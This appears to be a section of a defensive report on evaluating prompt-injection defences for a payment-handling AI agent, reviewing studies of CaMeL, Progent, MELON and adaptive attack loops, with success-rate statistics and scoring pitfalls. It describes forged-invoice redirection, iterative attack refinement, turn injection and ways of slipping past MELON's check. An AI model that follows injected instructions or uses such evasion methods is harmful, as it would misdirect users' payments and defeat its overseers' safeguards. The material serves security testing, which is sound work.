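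The 23.1 percent result for normal CaMeL reflects a programming error. When the quarantined reader extracted a value from a tool result, the software dropped the label that marked the value as untrusted, so the policies let it through. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. Strict CaMeL, which also tracks information that passes through the program's choices, stopped every attack. The experiment can't separate the effect of the bug from that of the stricter tracking. The bug shows why designers should test the installed software rather than rely on a proof about the design.

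Strict CaMeL reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 83 of 96 to 35. Its score of zero on forgeries is impressive only to the extent that the agent still did useful work, because an agent that did nothing would also have scored zero.

Random identifiers and Progent offered a much better balance, but this test can't show which is better. They differed by only seven successful attacks out of 108, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for their attack success rates overlap heavily, at roughly 21 to 38 percent for random identifiers and 15 to 31 percent for Progent. Only nine of the 108 forgeries were in the banking environment, so the comparison also provides little evidence about payments.

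Forgeries are harder to stop than commands, but this comparison may exaggerate the difference. The commands came from a public benchmark that model developers have had since 2024, while the forgeries were new. A fairer comparison would also include new commands written to defeat the model.

### Letting the attacker adapt

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to pass. In Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere applied such attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero. The attacks followed a loop, which would look like this for the accounts agent:

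1. Propose: an attacking model writes several emails meant to redirect Hartmann's payment.
2. Score: the tester runs the agent on each email and rates how close it came, for instance whether it quoted the false account number or put it in a payment call.
3. Select: the program keeps the most promising emails.
4. Update: the attacking model receives those emails, their scores and the agent's responses, and writes the next batch.

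The attacker can be a search program, a model trained by reinforcement learning, or a person. Spotlighting and the sandwich defence had held the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to as low as 1 percent, but the search program beat both more than 95 percent of the time. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected commands, rose from 2 to 96 percent. Three of the four classifiers failed more than 90 percent of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71 percent of the time. The 0.3 percent figure for spotlighting in the AgentVisor tests should therefore count only as a result against known attacks.

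Attacks on the MELON defence succeeded more often when the attacker knew how it worked. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear. The search program succeeded 76 percent of the time without this information. When given MELON's design, it wrote injections that triggered no malicious tool calls during the second run, and it succeeded 95 percent of the time.

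Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They compared the participants with the search program on a subset of scenarios. The participants collectively broke every scenario, and the program broke 69 percent. Hundreds of people were compared with one program, so the effort was unequal, but the result is still a good reason to have people attack the agent as well.

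These attackers had advantages that a stranger writing to the supplier mailbox would lack. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the search program received the classifiers' confidence scores. The results therefore show that successful attacks exist, but they don't measure how often outsiders will find them. An outsider can make up for some of this disadvantage by practising on the same commercial model. A more serious limit for the accounts agent is that Nasr and colleagues left out AgentDojo's banking environment, which they considered less realistic for today's agents.

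An adaptive attacker that is rewarded only for success tends to repeat whatever worked before, so the tester learns nothing about other weaknesses. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) addresses this with a catalogue of 132 techniques for constructing an injection. An attacking model writes an injection for each technique and reworks those that fail. The paper reports both the success rate and coverage, the share of techniques that succeeded at least once.

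In one cited test, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60 percent of scenarios. When the attacker used only turn injection, which fakes the structure of the conversation, the model withstood it in 36 percent, so the general attacker had missed a weakness.

AutoPI's catalogue covers ways of presenting a command, so someone testing the accounts agent would have to add forged records, planted criteria and plain lies. The loop works for these too, provided the score rewards attacks that lead the agent to a false conclusion as well as those that lead it to a wrong action.

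### An adaptive test of Progent

*The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 defences, none of which was a fixed policy enforced outside the model. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published an adaptive test of Progent, which is a defence of that kind. Their attack targeted the language model that writes Progent's rules by presenting the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorised.

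Both the agent and the rule-writing model were Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers used the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments, combined them with every attacker goal, and ran the whole study three times:

| Environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
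| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent held up, but the attack may have been weak. On Slack, it did worse than the standard attack, probably because, as Narisetty and colleagues suggest, its gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. It was a single handwritten template, without the repeated refinement that made Nasr and colleagues' attacks so effective. In the banking environment, the success rate rose slightly, but only from four to eight successes in 216 runs.

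The small model read the injections in the office environment but didn't follow them, even without Progent, so the office results add nothing to the comparison. They make up a third of each average and were bound to be zero. Without them, the averages are about 39, 6 and 4 percent.

With Progent, the agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task and completed far fewer tasks. Narisetty and colleagues recommend that tests also record how often a defence requires the user's approval.

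The 22.2 percent Choi and colleagues measured for Progent is the more worrying figure, although the two studies used different models and tasks. Their forgeries weren't tailored to Progent, yet many succeeded through actions its rules already allowed. Narisetty and colleagues propose testing an attack confined to permitted actions next. Against the accounts agent, such an attack might be a false invoice in an approved supplier's name.

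### How much a clean result proves

Strict CaMeL stopped all 108 forgeries, but its true failure rate could still be above zero. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95 percent level is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

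| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 9 | about 28% |
| 108 | about 2.8% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

The first row, nine attacks, is the number of banking forgeries in Choi and colleagues' test. Stopping all nine would be little evidence that an agent can safely pay invoices.

Small rates add up when an attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

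1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each email has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. If the rate is 2.8 percent, the highest compatible with 108 failed attacks, the attacker has an even chance after 25 emails.

Real attempts aren't independent, as the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 showed, so the tester should measure repeated attacks directly. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. A report that gives only the single-attempt rate greatly understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

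Running nine attacks 12 times each produces 108 runs but still tests only nine attacks. Narisetty and colleagues' three runs gave nearly the same averages, which shows that their result is repeatable for those attacks, but not how well a new attack would work.

The bound of 2.8 percent also applies only to attacks like those in the test. An attacker doesn't pick at random from the tester's collection, and a kind of forgery that nobody tested could succeed every time. The arithmetic gives a reason to distrust small tests, but a large test of old attacks isn't convincing either.

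### Scores that flatter the agent

An agent can seem to resist an attack because it never opened the planted document. When Zhan and colleagues planted loops of fake academic papers, Llama 3 70B entered these traps in only 5.6 percent of runs. However, it retrieved a paper and followed at least one reference in just 8 of its 450 runs, and it entered the trap in 7 of those 8. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate doubled from 25.3 to 50.9 percent when the researchers counted only the 110 runs in which it retrieved a paper and followed at least one reference. The accounts agent's tester should check each run's log and exclude runs in which the agent never read the planted email.

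Attacks can also fail because the agent is not competent enough to carry them out. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that attacks succeeded 17 percent of the time against Llama 4 Maverick and 20 percent against Claude Sonnet 3.7. But Llama completed only 22 percent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 83 percent for Claude, so its slightly lower attack success rate is weak evidence that it is safer.

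An agent may resist attacks in testing because it is excessively cautious, and this is hard to spot. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that no AgentDojo attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default prompt. The researchers saw in the logs that the agent often put off financial actions when some detail was missing, so they added an instruction to act without asking for clarification. If a company tests an accounts agent in this cautious state and later tells it to stop asking the clerk questions, the agent may be much less safe than it was in testing.

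Automatic scoring sometimes counts failed attacks as successful and successful attacks as failed. Four of the five benchmarks that *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* reviews rely mainly on fixed yes-or-no checks, such as whether a certain string appears. Choi and colleagues scored some of their attacks this way too. Suppose the agent tells the clerk, "A suspicious email gives the account as 4417, but I haven't used it." A program that searches for 4417 would count this as a successful attack. If the agent accepts the false number but writes it with a space in the middle, the program might count the attack as failed.

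Checks of actions can also be wrong. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, counts any call to certain tools as a successful attack, even when the tool does something harmless. This explains most of the 16.3 percent attack success rate that remained after they added their filter.

A language model used as the judge avoids the problem with strings, but it can misread an answer or be manipulated by the same injection. Nasr and colleagues found automatic judges unreliable and checked their successful attacks by hand. For the accounts agent, the tester can have the agent fill in a short form with the account number, its source, and whether anyone has verified it. Code can compare the form with the correct answers, and a person can read a sample of the free-text replies.

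A model's resistance to injection also depends on where the attack enters. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, put the same injected text either in a tool's output or in the description that tells the model what the tool does. Gemini 3 Flash followed the text 8.8 percent of the time when it was in the output and 74.6 percent when it was in the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9 and 6.8 percent. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs among the 13 models, which model was safer depended on where the researchers had put the text.

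Testing only the output led to a small median underestimate of 1.4 percentage points, but a designer can't know in advance whether a model is typical. The accounts agent's tester should therefore try the email body, the subject line, PDF attachments, notes in the supplier record, any saved memory, and the descriptions of tools that come from another company.

### When the model changes

Test results for one model may not hold for a new one, so the company should pin the agent to an exact model version and repeat the tests before switching. It should also repeat them before deploying changes to the agent's instructions, its tools or the format of the tools' output.

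When a company changes models, replaying the attacks that worked on the old one is a sensible start, but it can make the new model look more resistant than it is. Korgul and colleagues found that injections that beat GPT-5, the most resistant model in their study, also worked on the other models 82.5 percent of the time on average. For injections that beat DeepSeek-R1, the least resistant, the figure was only 39.1 percent. If the company moves from a weak model to a stronger one, many of its saved attacks will fail simply because they were developed against the weaker model. The tester also has to let the attacker adapt to the new model.

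An improvement against one attack can also make another easier. Damianakis and Psounis report that when Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that the user had pasted. The accounts clerk may well paste a supplier's email into the chat and ask what it means, so the tester should also try pasting every planted email into the chat.
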